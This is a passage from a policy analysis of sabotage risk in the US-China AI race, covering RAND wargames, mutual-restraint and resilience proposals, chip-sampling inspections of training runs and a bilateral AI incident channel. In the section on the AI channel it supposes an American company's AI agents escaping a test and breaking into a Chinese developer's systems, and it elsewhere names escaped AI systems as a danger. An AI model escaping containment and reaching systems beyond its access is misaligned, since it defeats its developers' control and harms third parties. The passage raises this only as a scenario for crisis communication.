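The pressure they felt makes sense under the earlier test, in which sabotage is worthwhile if rL > c + eK. Part of c, the cost of an operation, is the access it uses up. In that test's starting case, L is 100, c is 1 and eK is 3. If the operation would cut the chance of the feared outcome by 3.5 percentage points, rL is 3.5 and c + eK is 4, so the state should hold back. But if the rival is about to close the access anyway, using it sacrifices almost nothing. If access made up nearly all of c, c + eK falls to about 3, and sabotage becomes worthwhile even though the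 rival is no more threatening than before. A defensive AI that repairs software well could therefore provoke an attack, because the state would expect to lose its access soon.

RAND's third exercise, Breakwater, is its most direct test of whether rivals would attack each other's AI. The game's designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable, according to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The paper presents only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game is not yet good evidence of how often sabotage leads to war.

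RAND also ran seven Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. The escalation was scripted, so the games don't show that China would behave this way.

### How much can role-play tell us?

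These exercises are better at showing what a decision would depend on than at predicting it. If players disagree because only some expect AGI to bring lasting dominance, that is useful to know, since real officials would probably divide over the same question. The exercises can also expose gaps in planning. Players in Cyber Surprise repeatedly asked for prepared guidance on protecting infrastructure and working with allies. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, describes such exercises as a way to practise for a future that policymakers can still mostly only speculate about.

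Wargames are weak evidence about how likely war is. Players in Two Moonshots discussed options presented by their fictional staff. If the staff offer sabotage, some players will choose it who might never have thought of it themselves. If the staff don't suggest calling Beijing, fewer players may ask to do so. Players also know that the organisers expect a crisis, so they may be less willing than a real president to wait a week and see whether the problem goes away.

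The players in these exercises also didn't have to live with the results of their choices. That could make them bolder than real leaders, because a failed operation has no consequences for them, or more cautious, because they don't fear losing a real race. Most of RAND's players also weren't the people who would make these decisions in real life. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on AI and cyber threats that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in July 2026 with members of two House committees. Those players were closer to real power, though Congress wouldn't order a secret operation.

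Above all, American players can't show how China would react, and whether sabotage stays limited depends as much on the victim as on the attacker. They may assume that Chinese leaders share their view of AGI, or exaggerate Beijing's hostility. Even a well-informed American playing Xi would be guessing. An exercise with Chinese officials playing China would be more informative, although they might use it to send a message instead of playing honestly.

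Tantalus is stronger in one respect, because it is an experiment with hundreds of games rather than six discussions, and researchers can compare what players did with and without a threat. But Booth and Reddie acknowledge that players in an artificial setting may not behave like policymakers, and their game was not about AI.

### Mutual restraint

Several proposals would reduce the risk by making sabotage less attractive or less necessary. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of MAIM. He would support the promise with openness about American intentions, good intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, most importantly, a society that can withstand attacks.

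The proposal rests on his view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects thousands of small steps and uneven progress, with AI excelling in some fields long before others, and he expects that turning a scientific discovery into factories or weapons will take years. If so, there would be no single moment when a country gained total dominance or its rival had to attack. He thinks the more immediate dangers are terrorists with AI-designed diseases and AI systems that escape control, neither of which the United States could fix by sabotaging China.

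Mazarr admits that leaders may see things differently, and that a single dramatic threshold would undermine his argument. He reports that neither government currently seems to expect one. But opinions could change quickly if AI systems began to do most AI research themselves.

A promise not to sabotage is also hard to check. If a Chinese training run failed the week after the United States had signed, Beijing couldn't easily tell whether Washington had cheated. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is a modest precedent, since Chinese theft may have fallen for a while. But stolen material can turn up in a competitor's product, while corrupted training may leave no trace that anyone recognises. In Root's model of the race, both sides sabotage although both would do better by cooperating, which explains why each might suspect the other of cheating.

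Some parts of the proposal also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but the spying this requires could look like preparation for sabotage. He also wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. China would then see less of what the United States was doing, which might undo some of the reassurance. He compares this resilience to the submarines and missiles that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. The comparison works for deterring an attack, but a hidden AI project, unlike a hidden missile, might become more powerful every month.

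Even so, a promise could be useful. It would give officials who opposed an operation a strong argument inside their own government, and it would make a leaked plan embarrassing for the leader who had approved it.

### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less cooperation. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy is modeled on the Cold War, when the superpowers feared each other less because they were confident they could survive an attack and retaliate.

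In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says much of the danger comes from "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do. Mueller objects to assuming that one state will inevitably win the race and use that win to dominate the world.

The strategy has a practical advantage over a treaty because the United States can begin without China's consent. It also protects against accidents and criminals as well as China. But it mainly reassures the country that adopts it. If the United States is ahead, China is probably the more frightened of the two, and it would gain nothing from tougher American data centres and might worry about American weapons designed to defeat its own. China could adopt a similar strategy, but it has fewer advanced chips and might have trouble setting aside spare capacity.

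The preparations would also take years, and an alarming breakthrough might leave a country only a few months to replace its vulnerable software or build spare power stations. If a rival's AI could disarm the United States, these preparations would not protect it. Frelinger and Mueller consider such an advantage much less certain than most talk of a race implies. They are probably right about two countries with large nuclear arsenals, but the strategy offers little to a leader who disagrees with them.

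### Inspecting large AI projects

If each government could check what the other was building, it would have less reason to act on its worst fears. CNAS recommends that the United States develop better ways to track the inputs to AGI and to tell when a frontier system passes important levels of performance. The United States could do part of this alone, with satellites and trade data. Inspections would reveal more but would need the other side's agreement.

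Shavit (2023) proposed one system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Advanced chips would occasionally save a small record of the model they were training. The developer would keep an account of each training run, and inspectors would check records from a sample of chips against that account. Governments would also track where chips went, so that nobody could build a large secret cluster. The inspectors wouldn't normally need to see the model itself.

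Sampling works well against large violations. If 5% of a cluster's chips are doing forbidden work, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are, the chance falls to 39%. Developers' shift towards post-training makes detection harder, because they can spread that work over many smaller jobs that look like ordinary business. Inspectors who count chips would also miss a better algorithm that needed fewer of them.

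Inspections can make the inspected country less safe. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often fail to agree on arms limits because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal how to attack. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. Beijing would have reason to worry that the United States could use an American inspector's report on a Chinese computing cluster to sabotage it. An American company asked to admit Chinese inspectors would have reason to worry about the same thing, and might also fear for its trade secrets.

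Limiting inspectors to summaries, shown on equipment that both countries have examined, could reduce this problem. The equipment would be an attractive target for hackers. It would also take time to design and test, so the two governments would have to start well before either thought the other was close to AGI.

### The AI channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they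 did.

Such a channel would be most useful when nobody meant to attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese developer's systems, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese investigators blamed the American government, and explain which systems the agents had reached and how to shut them out. The warning would be more believable if it came early and included details that embarrassed the Americans.

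Deliberate sabotage is a harder case. The victim may not know it has anything to report. If it does know and asks about the attack, the saboteur can deny responsibility through the new channel as easily as in public, and may learn from the victim's questions how much the investigators have found. American officials would also depend on private companies to tell them what had happened, and waiting for the companies would take time that the channel is supposed to save.

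China may not answer a call in a crisis, either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Chinese officials have tended to withhold military contacts when they are angry, which is when American officials most want them. An AI channel that officials use every month for minor problems might be harder to cut off than one they keep for emergencies, because both sides would lose something by ending it.
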